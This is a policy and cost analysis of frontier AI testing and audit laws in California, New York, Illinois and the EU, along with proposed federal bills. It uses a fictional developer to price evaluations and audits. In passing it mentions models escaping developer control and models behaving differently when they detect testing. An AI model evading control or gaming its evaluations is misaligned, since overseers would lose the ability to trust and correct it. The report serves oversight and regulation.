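# Mandatory safety testing and audits for frontier AI: what they cost and whether they last

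## What frontier AI testing and audit laws require

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers wrote them to address rare but very large harms, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control. The companies have to assess their models for these dangers, document how they handle them and report what they find. One American state will also require them to pay an outside auditor.

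The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and the act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Among US states, California moved first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which was enacted on 29 September 2025 (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Congress has bills before it but has passed no comparable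 statute.

Illinois modelled its act on the other two, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes, and long passages of the three texts are identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models both in those states and everywhere else. That is roughly right for reporting but wrong for audits, which only Illinois requires.

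### One release, four duties

A fictional company, Northlake, helps distinguish the duties. It earned $4 billion last year and $7 billion over the last three years, during which it spent $12 billion developing AI. It plans to release a new model in March 2028. Like other developers of its size, it has published a safety framework that states which risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it does when a risk reaches that level. In the framework, Northlake promises that before each release, its scientists will measure how much the model helps an untrained person plan how to make a dangerous virus. If the model scores above a stated level, the company will hold it back until a filter blocks such requests.

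A safety test is an experiment on the model itself that measures a dangerous capability, a harmful tendency or the strength of a safeguard. For example, scientists give the model to one group of volunteers and only a search engine to another, then compare the plans the two groups produce. If the model scores just above the threshold, engineers add a filter, and a second test measures how often a determined user gets past it.

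Some months later, an outside auditor checks Northlake's logs, dates and signatures against the framework. She looks at whether the test took place before the release, whether the result reached the executive who had to approve it, and whether the engineers switched the filter on for every customer. This is a compliance audit, which compares what Northlake did with what the company and the law said it would do. Northlake would pass even if the test it promised was weak, as long as it ran that test faithfully. If it had replaced the promised test with a better one without saying so, the auditor would have to record a deviation.

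In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the test was any good. They ask whether a search engine is the right comparison, whether the company set a sensible threshold, and whether a filter that fails one time in two hundred is good enough for the particular danger. This requires scientific judgement, much deeper access, and a standard for what counts as "good enough". Most existing laws do not contain such a standard.

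The last duty is reporting. When Northlake releases a model, it must publish a document about it that includes summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, it must send a state agency a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of the risks from using its own models internally. It must report a serious incident to the authorities within 72 hours in New York or Illinois, and within 15 days in California. In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

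The three state laws let large developers choose their own safety tests. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses its danger levels, and must then comply with that framework or face a fine, but none of the laws names a test it must run. The laws also let the developer decide whether to use outside testers. The framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and the release report must state how far they were involved. Read literally, the laws allow a developer to report that they were not involved at all.

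In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law made the practice mandatory and left most of the frameworks' content to the industry.

### Coverage thresholds and risk thresholds

These laws use two kinds of threshold. A coverage threshold determines whether a law applies to Northlake, and a risk threshold determines how dangerous something must be before Northlake has to act on it.

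New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds as California. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (individual additions and multiplications), including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a retailer that trained a frontier model would have to include its retail sales. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little would have only the lighter duties.

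The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American figure and does not depend on revenue. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

The main risk threshold in the state laws is catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or by evading control. Information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count. The EU defines systemic risk by serious effects on health,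 safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale, with no minimum number of casualties.

Each developer also sets its own thresholds below the statutory definition, such as the score in Northlake's virus test. Crossing one does not make a release illegal in California, New York or Illinois. The consequence is whatever the developer promised in its framework.

Computing power is only a proxy for danger, so a model can meet one kind of threshold and not the other. The state laws would not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, but they would require every document for a harmless one trained with 10^27. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

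A reporting duty can also contain a risk threshold. Under the three state laws, unauthorised access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the weights of Northlake's model and nobody was hurt, Northlake would not have to report the theft unless it met another part of the definition.

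### The laws in force

| Law | Who it covers | What they owe | From when | Maximum penalty | Outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: release report; incident report within 15 days. Large: safety framework, risk summaries at release, quarterly summary of internal-use risks | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
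| New York RAISE Act | Same | As California, but incident report within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | As New York, but a yearly disclosure statement. Large: also a yearly compliance audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same as New York | Yes |
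| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue floor | Model evaluation including adversarial testing; risk assessment and mitigation; prompt reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 by 2 August 2027 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

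New York's amended statute sets its catastrophic-risk threshold at 50 people and has no training-cost test, matching the other two states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead gives New York's threshold as 100 people and includes a condition that training must cost more than $100 million.

Illinois delays its framework and audit requirements until 2028, but not its requirement for release reports, which starts in January 2027. For the first year, a large developer must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This may matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

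A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must provide a basic release report and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large frontier developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for those penalties, and the New York and Illinois acts expressly bar private lawsuits under them.

The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. For Northlake, with $4 billion in turnover, the European ceiling of 3% comes to $120 million. A first violation in any of the three states would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.025% of a year's revenue. Illinois and New York also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the listed penalty for breaking that rule is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

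The EU rules deal with testing more directly than the American ones. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model under standardised protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Article 55 duties and show the Commission that its way of meeting them is adequate. Signatories commit to writing a framework, sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and bringing in independent external evaluators. The last commitment has exceptions, such as when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

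Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these requirements. It can demand documents, require the provider to reduce a risk, and even order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Act does not require regular outside audits, but the Commission can evaluate a particular model when it sees cause, either itself or through experts it appoints.

Of the four, only Illinois requires developers to hire an outside auditor. The auditor checks each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure section. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no audit clause, as Morrison Foerster also notes, and no law in the table requires a developer to commission regular assessments of adequacy. All three states let a developer satisfy certain state duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. Illinois tries to keep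 a weaker federal rule from replacing its audit by designating only federal regimes that include independent audits.

### What Congress has before it

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), does include the adequacy assessment. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and it went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A developer has to meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier.

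| Tier | Size over 36 months | Main duties, added to those of the tier above in this table |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Release report; incident report within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of internal-use risks |
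| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous adequacy assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

The federal bill's spending test changes which developers count as large. A laboratory that earned $60 million over three years while spending $1.5 billion on AI falls below the states' revenue threshold but would be a large developer under the bill. A company with $2 billion in yearly sales and $600 million of AI spending over three years would be a large developer in California but in the bill's bottom tier.

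Northlake would fall in the top tier and so need both outside checks, a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. The audit would resemble the Illinois one. For the assessment, Northlake would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Department of Commerce licenses to assess developers. The bill also sets the missing standard for adequacy: mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This is an odd standard for a safety inspection, because a very useful model could pass with a level of danger that would make a mediocre one fail, and an IVO would have to estimate a product's benefits as well as its hazards.

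The compliance audit would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The deadline for the adequacy assessment would start to run only when Commerce first licenses an IVO with the capacity to do the work. The duty would never begin if no such IVO applied or if Commerce licensed none.

The bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than those in the state laws. Northlake would have to report theft of its weights or any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. Fines run to $1 million per violation and apply to frontier developers of every size. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a 30-day lapse could cost $30 million.

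The bill would also let the federal government stop a model, a power no state has taken. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. In exchange for these federal duties, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets of this clause.

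Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a rival draft among members of Congress in autumn 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft, one of several competing proposals. The draft would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Baker Botts does not specify whether these reviews would check compliance, adequacy or both.

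The coverage figures that Baker Botts gives come from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework would cover a developer of very large models if it earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that meet both of its tests.

The two proposals also differ on who may stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model by showing a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues the order and the developer can then contest it. Anthropic's draft,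 like the House bill, would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

### Voluntary commitments

Some of what developers do about safety is not required by law. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, September 2026). The accord is legally unenforceable, so no regulator can fine a signatory for failing to hire the auditor.

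California's SB 53 makes some voluntary commitments enforceable. The state lets developers decide whether to have outsiders test a model for biological risks. But if a large developer commits to that testing in its framework and doesn't do it, it can be penalized up to $1 million. The developer may still drop the commitment if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

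## What safety testing costs

Northlake promises a virus test in a few lines of its safety framework. To keep that promise, the company has to hire biologists, write tasks, recruit volunteers, run the model thousands of times and explain the results to people outside the company. Some of these costs recur with every model. Others pay for work that can be reused across several releases, so the total depends heavily on how often a company releases models and how quickly its tests stop being useful.

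### Choosing the risks and building the tasks

A company begins a testing campaign by deciding which dangers to look for and what results would be alarming. At this stage it pays mostly for the time of specialists in biology or computer security and of lawyers who know what the company has already promised. It does most of this work once and revises it as its models change.

Most of the cost of the later steps is also labour. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reports the cost drivers listed by the AI company Hugging Face: technical expertise, legal and standards expertise, knowledge of where and how people will use the system, data creation, and computing. Of these, only computing is mainly a machine cost.

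Next, experts have to build the tasks. To test whether its model can fix a failed virology experiment, Northlake needs them to write the questions, agree on the right answers and check that those answers can't be found with a search engine. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a cost of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Both are biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

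A company can reuse a benchmark on every later model for the price of the computing, but once a model outscores the experts, the benchmark can no longer help rule out a danger. METR observes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months, so building tasks is partly a recurring cost.

METR has the same problem with its software tasks, which it uses to measure how long a job a model can complete. The original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models had nearly saturated even the expanded set by early 2026, so METR had to design longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it would also need many more tasks to find the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, rather than half the time.

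### Drawing out the model's ability and running the tests

A model that fails a task at first may succeed with better instructions, more tools or more computing power. Testers call the search for these improvements elicitation. Engineers have to repeat it for each new model, and each variation they try uses computing power. A company can save money by doing less elicitation, but then a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try enough ways to help the model succeed.

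A test of AI models on unsolved mathematics problems gives a measure of what very hard tasks cost to run, though it is not a safety test. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports giving five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and its run cost roughly $20,000. The other four models solved none.

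Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. By the end, Astra had solved five problems, and computing for all the attempts had cost more than $220,000. Each successful attempt at the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the original $300 limit would have cut all of them off. Epoch warns that these extra attempts were not systematic. Still, a safety tester also has to choose a spending limit, and a determined attacker may have more money than the tester allowed for.

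Once the set-up is chosen, engineers prepare the data, connect the test software to the model and deal with whatever breaks as they run the full set of tasks. This work may take substantial engineering effort, according to Stein, Gandhi and colleagues in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). The company pays for the engineers and the computing again at every release.

Running the best available model on a benchmark is getting more expensive, even though reaching a fixed score is getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark records with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. On tests of science, mathematics and software repair, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The second price rose because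 newer models generate far more text while working through a problem. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the run costs ten times more.

Safety testers have to pay the rising price because they need to know what the newest model can do. Some runs of the software test in the dataset cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on a set of abstract puzzles. The yearly growth rate is less certain than these individual prices. It is estimated from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues left out the newer benchmarks that test models on long tasks with tools, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive.

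### Measuring people for comparison

A model's score is hard to interpret unless you know how people do on the same task. Northlake's virus test needs its volunteers, and a test of hacking ability needs professionals to show how long each task takes. Paying these people can cost far more than running the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current frontier models complete the hardest tasks they can manage half the time for roughly 3% of what the human labour would cost.

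*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) shows how testers time people on the tasks. Professionals worked in the same software environment as the models. The researchers recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. They kept 286 of about 460 attempts and discarded the rest because the person failed, broke a rule or worked on a task outside the set. Suppose Northlake wants two usable times for a 40-hour task, pays $100 an hour and needs 1.6 attempts for each usable time. Calibrating that task would cost $12,800. At 3% of the $4,000 cost of one human attempt, a model's attempt would cost about $120.

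Short tasks are much cheaper. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered each participant in a 4.5-hour mathematics contest $150 and a share of a $10,000 prize pool. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant for such a tournament and some further testing.

Laboratory work is at the other end of the range. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the volunteers worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate making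 a virus from its genetic sequence.

The trial's expenses included hourly pay and a completion bonus for the volunteers, a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous biology, reagents, DNA sequencing and locked-down laptops. It also needed approval from an ethics board, an independent statistician to assign the groups, and two coordinators to carry the samples so that the scientists judging them could not tell which group they came from. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also mentions trained safety officers who watched the volunteers throughout.

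METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors, puts the trial's total cost at $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 per volunteer, or $80 per scheduled laboratory hour. The trial cost less than LAB-Bench, but METR argues that staffing is a tighter constraint than money, because the trial took the dedicated attention of a team of four for more than a year.

Despite the expense, the trial's result was not very precise. In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size formula, applied to the success rate in the group without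 AI, suggests that raising that chance to 90% would take more than 400 people per group. Such a trial would cost less than five times as much, because part of the planning and laboratory costs would stay the same, but spending on volunteers' pay and supplies would grow with the number of participants.

METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year rather than for every model, with benchmarks in between, partly because eight weeks in a laboratory is longer than most developers wait between finishing and releasing a model. It says most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once volunteers are recruited.

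### Testing the safeguards and writing up

If the model turns out to be dangerous, Northlake adds its filter and tests that too. Engineers and outside specialists try to get the protected model to give forbidden help, and they have to start again whenever the model or the filter changes. Building the filter also costs money. METR thinks recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to build, but that is a cost of the safeguard, not of testing it.

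The rarer the failures a company wants to rule out, the more testing it needs. To be 95% confident that a filter fails less than once in 200 attempts, testers need about 600 independent attempts without a single failure. At half an hour each and $150 an hour, these would cost $45,000. To show with the same confidence that the filter fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000 attempts, which would cost $2.25 million. Automated attacks are cheaper, but they may miss attacks that a skilled person would think of.

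Some tests need special access to the model. The volunteers in Hong and colleagues' trial used models with the safety filters switched off, which a developer would not normally release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant outsiders non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Each contract takes up the time of lawyers and security staff as well as testers, and there is no published going rate.

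Finally, scientists must judge the results and write them up. They read long records of what the model did, look for broken tasks and cheating, and consider whether the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. In biology they must also decide what is safe to publish, and Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of outside experts about this. Northlake then needs one version of the report for its executives and another for the public.

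### A formula for a release and a year

A year of testing costs

*Y = F + n × (W + M + X)*

where *F* is the cost of work that serves several models, *n* is the number of releases, and the bracket holds the cost of each release: staff (*W*), running the model (*M*) and outside specialists with their access (*X*). The running cost is

*M = tasks × attempts per task × versions of the model × price per attempt*

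Suppose Northlake runs each of 500 tasks five times on a version with the filter and five times on a version without it, at an average of $50 per attempt. Then *M* is $250,000. Each release also takes 21 months of specialist staff time, at $40,000 a month including benefits and overheads, and outside testers charge $300,000 per release. Northlake also pays for one laboratory trial a year, at the price METR reports, and for timing people on 50 long tasks, at $12,800 per task. All these amounts except the price of the trial are invented for illustration.

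| Step | What Northlake pays for | Once a year | At each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Specialists, lawyers | $0.12 million | $0.04 million |
| Building tasks | Expert writers and checkers | $1.50 million | – |
| Drawing out full ability | Engineers | – | $0.32 million |
| Running the tests | Engineers, computing | – | $0.41 million |
| Measuring people | Laboratory trial, timed professionals | $2.54 million | – |
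| Testing safeguards | Staff, outside specialists and their access | – | $0.46 million |
| Writing up | Scientists, lawyers | – | $0.16 million |
| Total | | $4.16 million | $1.39 million |

If Northlake releases one model in the year, testing costs $5.55 million. If it releases four, testing costs $9.72 million, or $2.43 million per model, because the cost of the yearly work is spread across all four. The $9.72 million is about 0.24 per cent of Northlake's $4 billion in revenue.

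Computing makes up only $1 million of that $9.72 million. If its price tripled in a year and nothing else changed, the total would be $11.72 million. If the price rose eighteenfold, the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, the total would be $26.72 million, two-thirds of it for computing. That is probably too pessimistic for a developer, because Gundlach and colleagues used the prices that customers pay, while Northlake runs its own model on computers it already owns or rents. An outside evaluator without free access would pay the full increase.

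### What evaluators spend

The published budgets of specialist evaluators give a rough check on these figures. METR spent $8.23 million in 2024, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. About half went on salaries, and METR paid the technical staff named in the filing between $145,000 and $244,000. Elizabeth Barnes, listed in the filing as an executive, has since written that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff while those companies' pay is soaring.

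METR's accounts leave out part of the cost of its testing. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but they give it a significant amount of free computing on their models. A new evaluator that had to pay for the same access would need more money to do the same work.

Governments spend more. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allotted £66 million to the UK AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, but much of the institute's budget pays for research, so dividing it by the number of models would not give the price of a test.

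Free access to AI models can be worth as much as public funding. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, describes a separate government biosecurity initiative with £165 million in public funding. OpenAI and Anthropic are due to contribute credits and model access worth up to £200 million more.

### How much of this the law adds

Developers were paying for much of this before any law required it. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of that earlier mathematics benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and philanthropic donors funded the biology trial, which took place in the summer of 2025, before California passed SB 53.

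In a comment that NTIA cites, OpenAI concluded from this kind of record that voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before release. Another commenter, Protofect, answered the broader case for voluntary checks by pointing out that companies have few incentives to pay for external audits unless the law or their customers demand them. The two comments concern different steps. Developers have their own reasons to find out what a model can do, but weaker reasons to let an outsider check or to publish an embarrassing result.

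The cost of a law is the spending it requires beyond what the company would have spent anyway, counted separately for each step and never below zero. For example, a company that already spends more than the law requires on building test tasks still bears the full cost of an outside tester it would not otherwise have hired.

The state laws add very little to testing costs for a company like Northlake, because it already runs the tests in its framework. If half of its write-up work is done only because the law requires a public summary, that half costs $320,000 over four releases, or 3% of the $9.72 million. The other reporting duties and the Illinois audit are additional costs, but not testing costs.

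The European rules can add more, since signatories of the Code of Practice normally have to bring in external evaluators. If Northlake had never used outside testers, hiring them for four releases would add $1.2 million, for a total of $1.52 million, or 16% of the testing budget. This is a real change for many developers. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments today rely on public information and products.

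A rival that had spent only $1 million a year running public benchmarks would need another $8.72 million to match Northlake's programme. No state law requires it to do so, and a framework built around its cheaper tests would comply. The claim that mandatory testing adds little is therefore mostly right about the American laws in force, both because developers already test and because the laws require little testing beyond what developers choose to do. For the second reason, the laws also deserve little credit for the testing that takes place.

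The cost of a legal duty to test could change without any amendment to the law. If a competitor began releasing models faster in 2029 and Northlake wanted to drop the laboratory trial it had been running by choice, a law that specifically required the trial would cost the company $1.9 million a year from then on. California's law would impose that cost only briefly, because Northlake could revise its framework to remove the trial.

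## What an independent audit costs

Northlake would probably not pay an outside firm to check its compliance every year unless a law required it, so almost all of the cost of the Illinois audit comes from the law, unlike the cost of most of Northlake's testing. The audit requirement begins in 2028, so no developer has yet had to buy an audit under it. Anyone estimating the price has to work from the wording of the clause, researchers' rough estimates and audits of other kinds.

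### What the Illinois clause makes a developer buy

Under the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the developer chooses, hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and no part of the fee may depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after the start date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

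The audit covers only Section 10 of the act. The law firms Latham & Watkins and Cooley both describe it as an audit of compliance with the whole act, but the clause is limited to the requirements of "this Section". Those requirements cover the safety framework, the release reports, the regular summaries of internal-use risk, the ban on misleading statements and the rules on redaction. The 72-hour incident reports, the disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. The audit still partly covers incidents, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

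Section 10 also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, and this requirement probably affects the price of the audit more than anything else. If Northlake makes 200 promises in its framework instead of 20, the auditor has ten times as many to check. A developer can therefore lower its audit bill by promising less, although Section 10 lists ten subjects that every framework must cover.

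Northlake has to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The clause does not mention staff interviews or use of the model itself, so Northlake and the auditor would have to agree whether "materials" includes them. Northlake may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, take no notes and remove no copies. These are reasonable precautions to protect trade secrets, but they slow the auditor down and so add to the hours Northlake pays for.

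In the report, the auditor states whether Northlake substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviation, and recommends any needed improvements. The most laborious item is probably a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority to carry it out. Latham & Watkins suggests that an auditor might look for arrangements such as a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and written procedures for escalating an incident. A company without such arrangements would have to set them up first. The auditor must also disclose its methods, the information it reviewed, who did the work and any conflicts of interest they have.

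Northlake then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Under the statute, these regulators get a redacted version even when they ask for access to the report, though Cooley's summary doesn't mention redactions. Northlake must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, which takes lawyers' time. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years.

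A bad report has no automatic consequence. The auditor can't stop a release, and the act does not require Northlake to follow the recommendations. But the attorney general could use the report to decide where to look for violations. Cooley warns that the findings may also become evidence in other litigation, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege before the audit starts.

### Where the statute leaves the price open

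Illinois sets no fee, no minimum number of hours and no required level of certainty. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that refers to an established body of rules when the audit is of a company's accounts. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of frontier AI as nascent. The act also does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations".

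Suppose Northlake has promised to keep its virus filter switched on for every customer. One auditor spends an hour reading the release checklist and an engineer's signed statement. Another spends a week comparing the settings of 100 randomly chosen customers with the system logs. A third installs software that monitors every customer's settings all year. All three could report in good faith that Northlake substantially complied, but their fees would be very different.

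The wording of the promise matters too. If Northlake promises to run a named test before release, the auditor can check dates and records to see whether it did. If it promises safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the auditor has to judge whether they do. Northlake would then be paying for an adequacy assessment, even if it is called a compliance audit. Cooley expects AI audits to involve this kind of judgement, and lists verifying that safeguards work as one of the differences from financial, cybersecurity and privacy audits. The Illinois clause contains no general requirement to verify this.

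The Illinois act does not specify the period an audit must cover. It requires a large developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the finished report. An auditor hired in January 2028, when the framework duty also begins, would have a year of release reports to examine but almost no history of compliance with the framework under Illinois law. The first audits may therefore be cheaper, unless auditors also review what the developer did under California's act.

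### Four depths of audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate what audits of different depths cost. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an auditor can have in the conclusions and which kinds of error or deception remain possible. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main work | Rough price |
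|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without filters; organisation chart; written statements from the company | Run the auditor's own tests; read documents; interview key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; computing records; records of decisions; staff across departments | Repeat a sample of the company's tests; compare decisions with policy; check that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more |
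| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | Review major decisions as they happen; monitor for changes and undisclosed training | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; facilities at short notice | Several independent teams; tests of the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

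Auditors check Northlake's virus test differently at each level. At AAL-1, a small team reads the company's account of the test and spends a few weeks trying its own questions on the model. At AAL-2, the auditors repeat part of the test, read the release decision and interview the people who made it. They also check that customers are using the model Northlake tested. An AAL-3 auditor is already watching when Northlake decides to release the model, and can find out whether the company trained another, more dangerous model without telling anyone. At AAL-4, the auditors assume that Northlake may be trying to deceive them, and check its records against the computer chips.

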